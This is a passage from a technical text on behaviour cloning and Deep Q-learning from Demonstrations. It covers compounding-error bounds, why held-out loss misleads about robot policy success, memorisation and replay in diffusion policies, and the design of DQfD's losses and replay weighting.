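The average Road Runner episode in DQfD's recordings lasts about 1,100 decisions, or 74 seconds of play. The table shows the effect of different error rates over an episode of that length, assuming mistakes are independent and the clone never recovers from one.

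| Error rate on the expert's states | Mistakes if they did not compound | Chance of no mistake | Steps lost in the worst case | εT² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 0.002% | 1,001 | 12,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 | 33% | 433 | 1,210 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.11 | 90% | 58 | 121 |

A clone that matches the expert in 99.9% of decisions may therefore lose about 40% of the episode. For the two higher error rates, εT² exceeds the episode's 1,100 steps, so the bound is true but useless.

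Mistakes usually do less harm in real tasks. AlphaGo's policy network disagreed with the human player in 43% of held-out positions, yet it was good enough to propose moves for a program that beat a professional. Many Go positions have several good moves, and a player can often recover from a mediocre one. In Pong, a badly placed paddle usually loses one point, and the next serve brings the ball back to a familiar place.

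Let μ be the largest drop in the expert's Q-value that a single wrong action can cause. If μ is small and the clone also makes few mistakes in the states it reaches by itself, the loss is at most about μεT, which grows only in proportion to the episode length T. Behaviour cloning does nothing to ensure low error in those states. DAgger does, by having the expert label the states the learner reaches, but this needs an expert who is available during training. DQfD visits those states in its own play and learns from the rewards it gets there.

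The squared dependence on length may also be too pessimistic for plain behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, get a tighter bound by measuring error over whole episodes instead of single steps. Let ρ now be the probability that the clone departs from the expert at least once in an episode. If the total reward of an episode always lies between 0 and R, the clone's average total reward is at most ρR below the expert's.

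It remains to show that ρ is small. Suppose that training selects one policy from a set of |Π| candidates, that the expert's own policy is among them, and that the selected policy matches every recorded action. A candidate that departs from the expert in a fraction ρ of episodes will match all n demonstrations with probability (1 − ρ)^n, which is at most e^(−ρn). The probability that any such bad candidate passes is then at most |Π| · e^(−ρn). If we are willing to accept a failure probability of δ, this gives

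ρ ≤ ln(|Π| / δ) / n

This bound does not depend on the length of the episode. A longer episode gives the clone more chances to go wrong, but each demonstration also tests the candidates at more steps. For the probability-based loss that behaviour cloning normally uses, Foster and colleagues prove a similar bound of 8R · ln(2|Π| / δ) / n on the lost reward. If every step can earn one unit of reward, R equals the episode length T, and the bound grows in proportion to T rather than its square.

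The bound still depends on the number of demonstrations, n, which is usually five for DQfD. With n = 5 and δ = 0.05, the simple bound on ρ falls below 1 only if there are at most seven candidate policies. A network with 3.3 million parameters can represent far more than that. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for datasets this small, although this does not prove that the network will fail.

The result also depends on conditions that recordings of people tend to violate:

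- The same rule has to apply at every step. Atari networks satisfy this, because they use the same weights throughout the game. With a separate rule for each step, ln|Π| itself grows with the length, and the square returns.
- The expert has to act deterministically, which people do not. For an expert who varies, and a task with rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length.
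- The candidates have to include the expert's policy. DQfD's cloned networks probably break this condition in most games, since they could not fully fit even their training data. When no candidate matches the expert, the per-step error that remains can again cost an amount proportional to RT.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory under these conditions on the Atari game BeamRider. Their expert was a trained network that always took its most probable action, and the clone had the same architecture. When they lengthened the episodes from 50 to 500 decisions, the clone's loss relative to the expert did not grow. It fell slightly, perhaps because longer episodes contain more training data. The loss grew with length in a different task, which was to close brackets in the correct order. They attribute this to the expert, which has to be more complex to handle longer sequences.

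### What unlimited data does not fix

In some tasks, lack of data explains much of the failure. One of Cowling's policy types succeeded in 1 of 40 trials with 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 with 100. Kripner and Straka trained their simulated chess arm for the same number of updates with different amounts of data, and its success rate rose from 10% with 100 demonstrations to 60% with 10,000. But 40% of attempts still failed with the larger dataset, and these experiments don't show whether even more data would have prevented those failures.

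Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, removed the limit on the number of demonstrations. They wrote scripted experts that imitate people's smooth, varied and sometimes mistaken movements in simulated robot-arm tasks. Their simulator can generate up to 200,000 steps a second, fast enough to train a network on a continuous stream of new demonstrations. Such a network has no small dataset to memorise, so any failure must have another cause.

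Policies that chose one action at a time almost always failed, even with an endless supply of demonstrations. Policies that predicted 25 actions and carried them all out before observing the state again did far better. This may be because a policy that chooses more often has more chances to make an error, or because a policy that sees only the present state can lose track of the expert's plan. To test the second explanation, Park and Levine made the scripted expert pick a new plan at every step, so there was no long-term plan to follow. The gap between the two kinds of policy shrank but did not close, so both explanations may be partly right.

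Giving the network the previous 24 states lowered the training loss and the error in the predicted actions, but it could also lower the success rate, even though the extra states should help the network follow a plan. De Haan and Wen found a similar result, but here lack of data cannot be the reason. The network may have learned to copy the previous action, or a longer input may have more ways to differ from the training data once the network is in control. Park and Levine did not settle which of these was responsible.

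Park and Levine also changed the scale of the inputs without changing the information in them. In one version, a person chose the scale of each input by hand. In another, all inputs had the same range. In two more, they then multiplied the spatial position inputs by 0.1 or by 10. The training and validation errors were almost indistinguishable across the four versions, but the success rates differed substantially.

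Input scale matters because a network tends to give similar outputs for inputs that are numerically close. If positions are multiplied by 10, two states with the object in different places become far apart as inputs. If positions are multiplied by 0.1, the same two states become nearly identical, and differences in the joint angles have relatively more effect on the output. Networks trained at these two scales can fit the expert's states equally well and still act differently from each other in a state that the expert never visited.

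Park and Levine checked this on one task by computing the scripted expert's actions in the states that each policy reached on its own. The distance between the policy's actions and the expert's tracked success better than the error on demonstrations did. The comparison is imperfect because a policy can follow a different but equally good plan, and the averages come from only two training runs per setting.

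These experiments imply that having few recordings explains only some of a DQfD-style agent's errors. With more games of Pong, the score would no longer identify a particular rally, and the agent would see more positions of the ball and paddle. But the four images would still reveal the previous action, and a strong player would still almost never show how to recover from a beginner's mistakes.

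## Measuring overfitting, and when memorising the data helps

Held-out loss is the usual test for overfitting. When it starts to rise, the network is probably memorising, and the standard advice is to go back to the checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) with the lowest loss. For a policy that controls a robot, that checkpoint can be one that never completes the task.

### Stopping at the lowest held-out loss

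In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured how much following this advice reduces performance. Skilled operators recorded demonstrations by steering simulated robot arms with smartphones. The researchers trained networks on 70% of the recordings, held out the other 30%, and tested each checkpoint in 50 attempts at the task.

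| Task | Success of the best checkpoint | Success of the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put a square nut on a peg | 80.7% | 2.7% |
| Move a hammer between two bins, using two arms | 64.0% | 0.7% |

These are averages over three training runs. The figures for the best checkpoints are somewhat inflated, because the same 50 attempts were used to pick the best of 40 checkpoints and to measure its success rate. If all 40 had a true success rate of 70%, the best would score about 84% by luck alone. That 14-point difference is far too small to explain the gaps in the table. The held-out loss was lowest early in training, and the success rate often kept rising long after the loss had started to rise.

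Kripner and Straka's results with a chess robot arm suggest why the early minimum in held-out loss is such a bad place to stop. They fine-tuned π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a robot policy built on a network pretrained on images and text), on between 100 and 10,000 simulated demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations, one pass over the data takes about 1,650 updates. Held-out loss was lowest at about 2,000 updates, when the network had seen each demonstration little more than once.

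No model succeeded before about 4,000 updates, whatever the size of its dataset. With 10,000 demonstrations, 4,000 updates cover only about 2% of the data, so those models failed because they had not yet learned to control the arm and had no opportunity to overfit. With 100 demonstrations, the success rate reached 10% after roughly 100 passes through the data and a short final phase in which the learning rate fell to zero. Kripner and Straka found no dataset size at which extra passes lowered the success rate by more than the measurement noise.

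He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, ran a similar check on a diffusion policy, which generates an action chunk (a short sequence of future actions) by starting from random numbers and removing noise step by step. They held out a third of their recordings, and the loss on these was lowest after about 650 training steps. At that point the policy's actions were still far from the expert's, even on the recordings it had trained on.

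In these experiments, stopping training early hurt performance more than overfitting did. That doesn't make overfitting beneficial, because a network that trained for just as long without memorising might do even better.

### How the loss can rise while the actions improve

Suppose a policy gives each action a probability, and its loss in a state is −ln p, where p is the probability it gives the expert's action. Early in training, it gives the expert's action a probability of 0.4 in every held-out state. Its average loss is 0.92, and it picks the expert's action 40% of the time. Later, it gives that action 0.99 in eight states out of ten and 0.001 in the other two. It now picks the expert's action 79% of the time, but its average loss has risen to 1.39, because the two confident mistakes add more to the loss than the eight good predictions remove.

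The loss of a diffusion policy can mislead even more. In training, the computer takes a recorded action a, adds random noise ε scaled by a noise level σ, and asks the network to work out the noise from the result:

x = a + σε

Now take a held-out state and a network that has completely memorised its data. It treats x as a noisy version of a₁, the action from the most similar training state, and so predicts the noise as (x − a₁)/σ. Its squared error is

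((x − a₁)/σ − ε)² = (a − a₁)² / σ²

If a₁ differs from the expert's action by 0.1 and σ is 0.05, the memorising network's squared error is 4. A network that has learned nothing and always predicts zero noise would average 1. Yet the action the memorising network would finally output is only 0.1 away from the expert's. Training averages over many noise levels, and errors like this at the low ones can dominate the held-out loss.

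Cowling found the predicted pattern in 700 checkpoints from 70 training runs. For diffusion policies and for SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model with a similar loss, the held-out loss at every dataset size was lowest at the first saved checkpoint. By the end of training, it had risen to between 2 and 5.3 times that value. Over the same period, the error in the policies' actions stayed roughly level when there were few demonstrations and fell by up to 29% when there were 200. For ACT, a policy that predicts its action chunk directly, the loss is itself an action error, and the two measures agreed.

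Cowling ran only the final checkpoints on the robot, so his experiment doesn't show whether success rose along with the loss. It does suggest that action error is the better measure.

### Does action error predict success?

Allshire and colleagues tested this on the models they had trained while choosing a design for their two-armed robot. The models differed in architecture, batch size and length of training, but all learned from the same 7,000-hour internal dataset. Each model made 50 attempts at each of three tasks: throwing bottles into a bin, loading plates into a dish rack and turning mugs the right way up.

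Models with a lower training loss succeeded more often, and so did models with a lower action error on held-out demonstrations. Action error had the strongest relation to success, while held-out loss had no significant relation to it. In one run, the held-out loss fell and then rose while the robot's performance kept improving.

This dataset was large, at 7,000 hours. At 30 steps a second, 200,000 updates on batches of 4,608 examples amount to about 1.2 passes over it. Held-out loss can evidently be misleading without thousands of passes, perhaps because neighbouring frames are so similar that even one pass repeats each motion many times.

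Cowling's results for action error are much less encouraging. He trained ACT, diffusion policies, SmolVLA and π0.5 on 12 to 200 demonstrations of one task, in which a small arm picks a green ball from between two red ones and drops it in a basket. He then compared the held-out action error of 82 final checkpoints with their success in 930 trials on the real arm. The table gives the rank correlations, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success.

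| Policy | Correlation of error with success | Correlation expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Correlation among policies trained on the same demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion policy, pauses removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion policy, original recordings | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

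For ACT, the correlation between the error and the success rate is −0.88, but the number of demonstrations could account for it. More demonstrations lower the error and raise the success rate, so the two would be correlated even if the error carried no other information. Cowling simulated trials in which success depended only on the number of demonstrations, and the correlations (next column) were about the same. With that number held fixed, the error predicted almost nothing about success. However, ten trials per checkpoint give a noisy measure of success, so this analysis could have missed a modest relation.

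The chess arm gives a similar result with far less noise. After about 79,000 updates, the action error was between 22 and 24 mm for all five dataset sizes, but the success rate ranged from 8% to 48% in 1,000 trials per model.

These findings are compatible with those of Allshire and colleagues, who compared very different designs on the same data, including some models that hardly worked. Action error may be good enough to separate models that have learned the task from those that have not, but too coarse to rank the ones that have.

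How well training loss predicts success depends even more on which models are being compared. In Allshire's experiments, models with lower training loss succeeded more often, because every model had the same data to fit. In Cowling's experiments, the policies trained on only 12 demonstrations had the lowest training loss but succeeded least often.

Action error also favours policies that average the expert's choices. Suppose the expert passes an obstacle on the left (−1) half the time and on the right (+1) the other half. A policy that copies this behaviour has an average squared error of 2, because its choice differs from the recorded one half the time. A policy that always outputs 0 has an error of only 1, but it drives straight into the obstacle. Allshire and colleagues found a related problem when they lowered a diffusion policy's action error just by running fewer denoising steps, which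 didn't make the robot any better.

### Arms that never start

Much of the gap between action error and success in Cowling's study came from trials in which the arms never left their resting position. This happened in almost all trials of diffusion policies trained on the original recordings and in 47% of trials of SmolVLA, but never with ACT or π0.5.

Testing on held-out demonstrations cannot reveal this failure and even favours it, because a policy that would wait forever correctly predicts the pauses at the start of the recordings. At 200 demonstrations, the diffusion policies trained on these recordings had the lowest action error of all the policies, but across all dataset sizes they succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials.

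SmolVLA and π0.5 give the cleanest comparison because Cowling measured both over the same 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their action errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of trials and π0.5 in 73%. In the trials where the arm started, the rates were 71% and 73%.

Four copies of SmolVLA trained on the same 200 demonstrations started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten trials, although their action errors differed by only about 1%. The same diffusion policy checkpoints started in 2 of 50 trials in dim light and 16 of 50 in a brighter room, which was closer to the conditions of the recordings.

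Among the SmolVLA trials in which the arm did start, action error predicted success well, with a correlation of −0.81. Cowling takes this as evidence that the measure works once trials in which the arm never starts are excluded. He may be right, but the error still follows the number of demonstrations almost perfectly, and he doesn't report whether it helps predict success in these trials once that number is known. He suggests testing directly for the failure to start by showing the policy the opening frames of a held-out demonstration and checking whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second.

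### Policies that replay their recordings

He et al. argue that diffusion policies do well on small datasets because they memorise the training data. In their account, the policy finds the training image most similar to the current camera image and replays the action chunk that followed it. It then repeats the process with a new camera image, so it can respond to changes while using only actions from the training data.

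They trained a policy on 30 demonstrations of a robot arm grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different place. To detect replay, they compared each motion the policy produced with the recorded motions:

similarity = 1 − (distance to the closest recording) / (distance between the two closest recordings)

An exact replay scores 1, and a motion halfway between two recordings scores 0.5. When the cup was placed between two demonstrated positions, the policy closely followed one of the neighbouring recordings. If it had learned how the grasp should vary with the cup's position, it should have produced an intermediate motion. When He and colleagues replaced the view from the fixed camera with a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy still produced a recorded motion. With unfamiliar images, it tended to produce the same one or two recorded motions.

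Placing the cup between two positions is a better test than showing the policy a cat or a dog. Almost any policy has to output something when shown a cat, and a familiar motion is a reasonable choice. Only the intermediate positions distinguish a policy that has learned a general rule from one that replays memorised motions.

If the account is right, an explicit lookup table should work just as well, so He and colleagues built one. A small network turns the camera images into a list of features, the program finds the stored frame with the most similar features, and the robot carries out the actions recorded from that frame onward. With the cup in the demonstrated positions, this table and the diffusion policy both succeeded every time. The table needed 0.009 seconds per decision and 45.5 MB of memory, while the diffusion policy needed 2.65 seconds and 5.3 GB. A table that compared raw pixels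 succeeded in only 63% of trials.

Success in the demonstrated positions shows that replay is sufficient there, but not that the table would match the diffusion policy everywhere else. One grasping task is also a narrow basis for a general claim. He et al. limit their conclusion to sparse data, and in a revised abstract they report that a policy with substantial pretraining did interpolate between recorded actions.

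*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) measures how often a diffusion policy's output falls very close to a training action, and compares this with how often a fresh action from the demonstrator does. The policies' outputs often did, but the demonstrator's actions almost never did, so the closeness was not due to densely packed data. The policies copied training actions less when they were trained on more data. With enough data, the policy trained on a single action per situation almost entirely stopped copying and still had a low error, so it had learned something that generalised across situations.

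Replay could also help explain Cowling's motionless arms. His diffusion policies carry out 24 steps, or 0.8 seconds, between observations. If the demonstrator waited longer than that to move, the chunk recorded from the first frame contains no movement. A policy that replays it will receive an unchanged image and replay it again. ACT carries out 100 steps at a time and always started, which fits this explanation. But SmolVLA and π0.5 both carry out 50, and only SmolVLA got stuck, so something else must also be involved.

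### When more demonstrations do worse

Park and Levine reproduced the mismatch between held-out loss and success in simulation, using scripted experts. On two tasks, with 30,000 and 10,000 demonstrations, success generally held steady or rose while the held-out loss kept growing. The policies did much worse at the point of lowest held-out loss than at the end of training.

Park and Levine also found that more data can make a policy worse. Policies trained on 10,000 demonstrations succeeded slightly more often than policies trained on 50,000 in one task and 30,000 in another. Both differences were statistically significant over four independently drawn datasets of each size. Other researchers had seen this in driving and robotics and suspected that their larger datasets differed in kind from the smaller ones. Park and Levine ruled that out by collecting both sizes of dataset from the same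 scripted expert.

This is no reason to record fewer demonstrations. Even their smaller datasets had 10,000 episodes, about 2,000 times as many as DQfD typically had for an Atari game. At the sizes people usually record, extra data helped a great deal for both Cowling's arm and the chess arm. Still, the finding suggests that fitting particular demonstrations closely can be an advantage in itself. Park and Levine consider three explanations.

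**The loss measures the wrong thing.** Their policies used flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion and has a similar loss. Action error tracked success better than this loss did, but it levelled off after about 200,000 training steps while success continued to rise. It also did not fully account for the better results from smaller datasets. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan et al., 2026) gives some indirect support for this explanation, because it found that a simple policy trained by regression, which outputs an action in two steps, essentially matched flow-based policies. If control depends so little on fitting the whole distribution of expert actions, a loss that measures that fit will be a poor guide to success. This explains how the held-out loss can mislead, but not why more data should hurt.

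Limited network size is an unlikely explanation for the better results with smaller datasets. A network of limited size might fit a larger dataset less well, but Park and Levine found that smaller datasets still did better with networks four times as large, with 540 million parameters. They had only two training runs per setting, however. Too little training is harder to rule out. After the same number of updates, a network has trained on each of 50,000 demonstrations only a fifth as often as on each of 10,000. Cowling's diffusion policies needed longer training to benefit fully from larger datasets. On the chess arm, though, extra data made little difference when training was short, and did no visible harm.

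**Overfitting keeps the policy near the demonstrations.** A policy that closely follows one recorded motion tends to stay in states like those in the recording, where it has learned which actions to take. A policy that blends many motions may drift into states that no demonstration covers. This is the least tested of the three explanations. Park and Levine did not measure whether more overfitted policies stay closer to the data.

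Two observations fit the third explanation. Kripner and Straka noticed that their trained policies' movements varied less than those of either the scripted expert or the human operator. In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) compared the action chunks produced by eight vision-language-action models with the demonstrations from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. Every model's chunks were typically closer to their nearest training chunk than a real demonstrator's held-out chunks were to theirs. Neither observation shows that staying close to the demonstrations caused the policies to succeed. Testing that would require varying how strongly policies replay the demonstrations while keeping the rest of their training the same.

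### Memorised actions and features that generalise

A lookup table returns only recorded actions, but it still needs a way to match the current state to a similar recorded one. That match depends on how states are represented, and a representation can generalise well even when every action is copied.

Grachev and colleagues separated the two by building a lookup policy for 40 of LIBERO's 130 tasks, with about 42 demonstrations per task. The policy stores the recorded action chunks. For each new observation, it finds the 13 most similar frames, at most one per demonstration, and averages their chunks, giving closer matches more weight. It involves no training on the robot data, and its image features come from a network trained to classify photographs.

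| Version of the lookup policy | Success in 2,000 trials |
| --- | --- |
| Full version | 91.7% |
| Copies only the nearest demonstration | 78.6% |
| Stores 10% of the demonstrations | 77.4% |
| Ignores the written instruction | 64.6% |
| Compares 16 × 16 pixels instead of learned features | 57.2% |

The first and last rows use the same stored actions, so their 34.5-point difference comes entirely from how the policy measures similarity. When it compared raw pixels, the policy failed every trial in one group of ten tasks, where several small objects share a scene and only a few pixels distinguish them. The second row shows that averaging over several demonstrations, a simple form of interpolation, improved on pure replay by 13 points.

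The best trained model, π0.5, succeeded in 97.7% of trials, so replay can achieve most, but not all, of the success possible on this benchmark. The models also do more than look up frames by their features. After training on LIBERO, the features of one model, π0, had collapsed into a single cluster for each task. A lookup policy succeeded in 86.9% of trials using π0's features from before that training, but in only 17.9% using the collapsed features. The full π0 model still succeeded in 71.9%, so it must have used information that the lookup policy could not.

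This suggests measuring the representation directly, instead of the policy's loss or its output. Grachev and colleagues propose a score that they call local action consistency. For each held-out state, it compares the actions recorded in the eight most similar training states with those recorded at all moments of the same task:

consistency = 1 − (average squared distance to the neighbours' actions) / (average squared distance to all the task's actions)

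The score approaches 1 when the features place states that call for the same action close together, and it is 0 when the neighbours are no better than random moments from the task. The collapsed features scored 0.55, and all the other feature sets scored between 0.76 and 0.88. Excluding features that had been trained on the held-out demonstrations, the score had a correlation of 0.78 with the success of lookup policies, though it could not reliably rank similar ones. Nobody has shown that it predicts the success of an ordinary trained policy, and a few episodes of Atari would leave little held-out data to compute it on.

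Irrelevant inputs can keep a policy from treating similar situations alike. When Mandlekar and colleagues gave policies the speed of the gripper or extra joint readings, in addition to exact object positions, success rates fell by 49% to 88% in relative terms. They suspect that the policies overfitted to the additional inputs. Two moments that call for the same action can differ in speed, and a network that relies on speed will fail to match them. This memorisation is harmful because it ties the correct action to irrelevant details.

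### Where replay fails

Replay works when a recorded action is close enough to the right one, which depends on how densely the demonstrations cover the task. If they cover a table in a square grid with spacing d, an object can be up to 0.71d from the nearest demonstrated position. A robot that replays the grasp from that position will miss by the distance between the two, and it succeeds only if the gripper can tolerate that error.

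Cowling measured these distances with the front camera. A held-out ball was typically 19 mm from the nearest training ball with 12 demonstrations and 5 mm with 200. Since the balls are about 30 mm wide, copying the nearest grasp could plausibly work with 200 demonstrations, but with 12 the gripper would often close beside the ball. With 12 demonstrations, but not with 200, success tended to be lower at positions far from the training data. This is consistent with copying, but with only ten test positions it could be chance.

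The chess task requires much more precision. The king can stand up to 8 mm from the centre of its square, and a grasp that is a few millimetres off topples it. A board has 4,032 possible moves between squares, so 100 demonstrations cover at most 2.5% of them. A policy could combine the pick-up from one recording with the placement from another, but would still have fewer than two recorded pick-ups per square on average. It is therefore unlikely to have one that matches the king's position closely enough to copy, which probably helps explain why 100 demonstrations gave only 10% success.

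Averaging does not remove the limit, because a weighted average always lies between its smallest and largest inputs and so cannot reach further than the furthest demonstration. Grachev and colleagues found that their lookup policy lost less performance than any trained model when they changed the camera angle, lighting or layout, but those changes mostly left the required motions the same. They state that retrieval cannot go beyond what is in its memory.

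Policies trained on good demonstrations are also weak at recovering from mistakes, because good demonstrators make few of them. Allshire and colleagues trained a policy on ten hours of carefully recorded box folding, and it scored only 24%. It seemed to have learned the overall task but did poorly at the small adjustments within it. They improved it by letting it run, having a person take over when it got into difficulty, and adding those recordings to the training data. Each round took no more than an hour and a half.

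Finally, memorising is less useful for predicting outcomes than for choosing actions. If a cup moves by a centimetre, the right grasp usually moves by about a centimetre too, so the old action is nearly correct. But the same small shift can change the outcome completely, from a successful grasp to a toppled cup. In Kripner and Straka's experiments, the policy kept improving over about 100 passes through its demonstrations, while the value function built on the same kind of network had memorised its episodes within two passes. The evidence that memorising helps comes almost entirely from policies that only copy actions. DQfD also has to learn Q-values from its demonstrations, and fitting a few recordings closely may help much less with those.

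## Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations: four losses on a small dataset

DQfD trains a network on a few recordings of a human player. The network has to give the human's action the highest Q-value, so that the agent plays sensibly from its first game. Its Q-values also have to predict future reward, so that reinforcement learning can improve on them. Hester and colleagues trained the network with four losses at once, and in almost every game their agent started much better than one trained without demonstrations. They included one of the losses to prevent overfitting but never tested whether the agent needed it.

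### Pre-training, then play

At the start, the replay buffer holds only the human's transitions, and the network has random weights. For the first 750,000 updates the agent does not play at all. Each update draws a batch of demonstrated transitions and adjusts the weights to reduce the combined loss

J = J_DQ + J_n + J_E + 0.00001 · J_L2

| Term | What it penalises | Where it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
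| J_DQ, one-step TD loss | A gap between a Q-value and a target one step ahead | All transitions |
| J_n, ten-step TD loss | A gap between a Q-value and a target ten steps ahead | All transitions |
| J_E, margin loss | Any other action whose Q-value comes within 0.8 of the human's action | Demonstrations only |
| J_L2, L2 penalty | Large weights and biases | The whole network |

Then the agent begins to play. It takes the action with the highest Q-value 99% of the time and picks one at random otherwise. Its transitions go into the same buffer as the demonstrations. When the buffer is full, new transitions replace the agent's oldest ones but never a demonstration. The margin loss therefore keeps pulling the network towards the human's choices throughout training, even in games where the agent has become the better player.

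Hester and colleagues also changed the rewards. DQN had clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so a reward of 25,000 in the game Private Eye counted the same as a reward of 10. DQfD replaces a reward r with sign(r) · log(1 + |r|), which turns 25,000 into 10.1 and 10 into 2.4.

### Why Q-learning alone drifts towards untested actions

Suppose in a recorded state s the player moved right, received no reward and reached state s′, where they moved right again. The network estimates the value of moving right in s′ at 2.0 and of moving up, which the player never tried there, at 2.6. The 2.6 is a guess that comes from the random starting weights and what the network has learned about other actions. Q-learning builds its target from the highest value in s′, so the target for moving right in s is 0.99 × 2.6 = 2.57, when it should be 0.99 × 2.0 = 1.98.

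An agent playing the game would soon try moving up, get less than it expected and correct the value. The recordings contain no transition that could correct it, and during pre-training the error spreads to the states that come before s. Hester and colleagues call such values ungrounded.

The error can also grow, because neighbouring states look alike and raising a value in s tends to raise the values in s′, including those of untested actions. DQfD computes its targets with an older copy of the network, refreshed every 10,000 updates, so pre-training has 75 rounds. If each round leaves the untested value in the next state 5% above the value just learned for the recorded action, and there are no rewards, each round multiplies the values by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04. Over 75 rounds, the values grow by a factor of about 18.

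Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the problem extrapolation error and showed that plenty of expert data does not prevent it. They recorded a million transitions from a trained expert controlling a simulated hopping robot, then trained a new agent on the recordings with DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions. The agent soon selected actions the expert did not take, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* that a network trained only on good play cannot learn whether the demonstrated action was good or whether every action in that state would have been.

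Runaway targets are only part of the problem. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of agents on Atari games. Both agents trained on the same batches in the same order, but only one of them played. The passive agent usually did far worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, averaged over 57 games.

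When Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent the active agent's targets, its values no longer diverged, but it still learned effectively only in the easiest games, such as Pong. They conclude that the main cause is that the network extrapolates wrongly to actions that are rare in the data, and the targets then amplify these errors. This is a form of overfitting, since the network fits the values of recorded actions and gets the others wrong. The passive agents did better relative to the active ones when the active agents took more random actions, so it should be especially difficult to learn values from recordings of a skilled player, who makes few obvious mistakes.

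### What each loss contributes

The one-step loss is a version of DQN's usual loss called double Q-learning:

J_DQ = ( r + γ · Q(s′, a*; θ′) − Q(s, a; θ) )²

Here θ is the current weights, θ′ is the older copy, and a* is the action with the highest value in s′ under the current network. Choosing the action with one network and valuing it with the other reduces the upward bias that comes from taking a maximum over noisy estimates. This helps little with untested actions, because the older copy wasn't trained on them either. The loss is meant to make the values of successive states consistent so that reinforcement learning can build on them.

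The ten-step loss replaces the target with ten recorded rewards and one estimate:

r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ⁹ r_{t+9} + γ¹⁰ · max Q(s_{t+10}, a)

Ten-step targets carry rewards back to earlier states sooner. If a value moves back only one transition per refresh of the target network, 75 refreshes carry it back 75 transitions, or five seconds of play. With ten-step targets, the same number of refreshes carries it back 50 seconds. Networks generalise between similar states, so in practice values may travel faster than this. The ten-step target also depends less on the network's own estimates, because it multiplies them by γ¹⁰, which is only 0.904. In the earlier example, the factor per round falls from 1.04 to 0.904 × 1.05 = 0.95, so the values shrink instead of growing.

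The margin loss deals with untested actions directly:

J_E = max over a of [ Q(s, a) + l(a) ] − Q(s, a_E)

The human's action is a_E, and the margin l(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. Suppose the human's action has a Q-value of 2.0 and two other actions have 1.5 and 0.3. Adding the margins gives 2.0, 2.3 and 1.1. The largest is 2.3, so the loss is 2.3 − 2.0 = 0.3. Training pushes the 1.5 down and the 2.0 up until they are 0.8 apart and the loss is zero. It doesn't push down the 0.3, which is already more than 0.8 below the human's action.

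The margin loss keeps the untested values below the tested ones, but it also makes some Q-values wrong. In Pong, winning a point is worth log 2, or 0.69, after the rewards are transformed. A margin of 0.8 therefore requires every other action's value to be lower than that of the human's action by more than a whole point, although moving the wrong way for a fifteenth of a second rarely decides a rally. Ostrovski and colleagues note that Pong has only three distinct actions, so many of DQfD's 18 joystick actions must do the same thing and have equal true values, but the margin loss still requires them to differ. The network cannot satisfy both the margin loss and the Bellman equation on the demonstrated states, so training produces a compromise between them.

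The margin loss would not be enough by itself either, because it compares actions only within a single state. Adding 100 to every Q-value in one state would not change the loss. The TD losses are needed to tie the Q-values to the rewards.

Only the L2 penalty addresses overfitting in the ordinary sense. It adds the squares of all weights and biases to the loss, which pulls them towards zero. Hester and colleagues say they added it because the demonstration dataset is relatively small.

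### How often the agent revisits the demonstrations

Once the agent starts playing, its own transitions soon outnumber the human's. DQfD compensates through prioritised replay, which draws transitions with a large TD error δ more often. Demonstrations are still weighted by (|δ| + 1)^0.4, as in pre-training, but the agent's own transitions are weighted by (|δ| + 0.001)^0.4.

| TD error | Weight of a demonstration | Weight of the agent's own transition | Ratio |
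| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 0.40 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.74 | 1.55 | 1.1 |

The bonus matters most for transitions that the network already predicts well. If the buffer holds a million of the agent's own transitions, as in DQN, and typical errors are about 0.1, an average set of demonstrations supplies 5% of the draws, or 1.7 transitions in a batch of 32, compared with 0.7 under uniform sampling. If DQfD also updates once every four transitions, as DQN does, 50 million transitions of play add about 21 million draws from the demonstrations, nearly as many as the 24 million in pre-training.

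These extra draws have less influence than their number suggests, because the algorithm multiplies each transition's loss by a correction factor that is smaller for transitions more likely to be selected. The correction strengthens during training until, on average, it cancels the effect of the priorities. By the end, a demonstration is drawn more often than a similar transition from the agent's own experience, but each draw counts for proportionally less.

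The share of demonstrations rose during training in Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very hard to find, but settled at a nearly constant level in most other games. Hester and colleagues suggest that in the hardest games the demonstrations become more useful as the agent reaches new screens.

There is also a theoretical reason to keep the demonstrations. Let V_e be the reward that the expert can expect from the start of an episode, V the reward that the agent can expect, and F the network's own estimate of V. Then

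V_e − V = (V_e − F) + (F − V)

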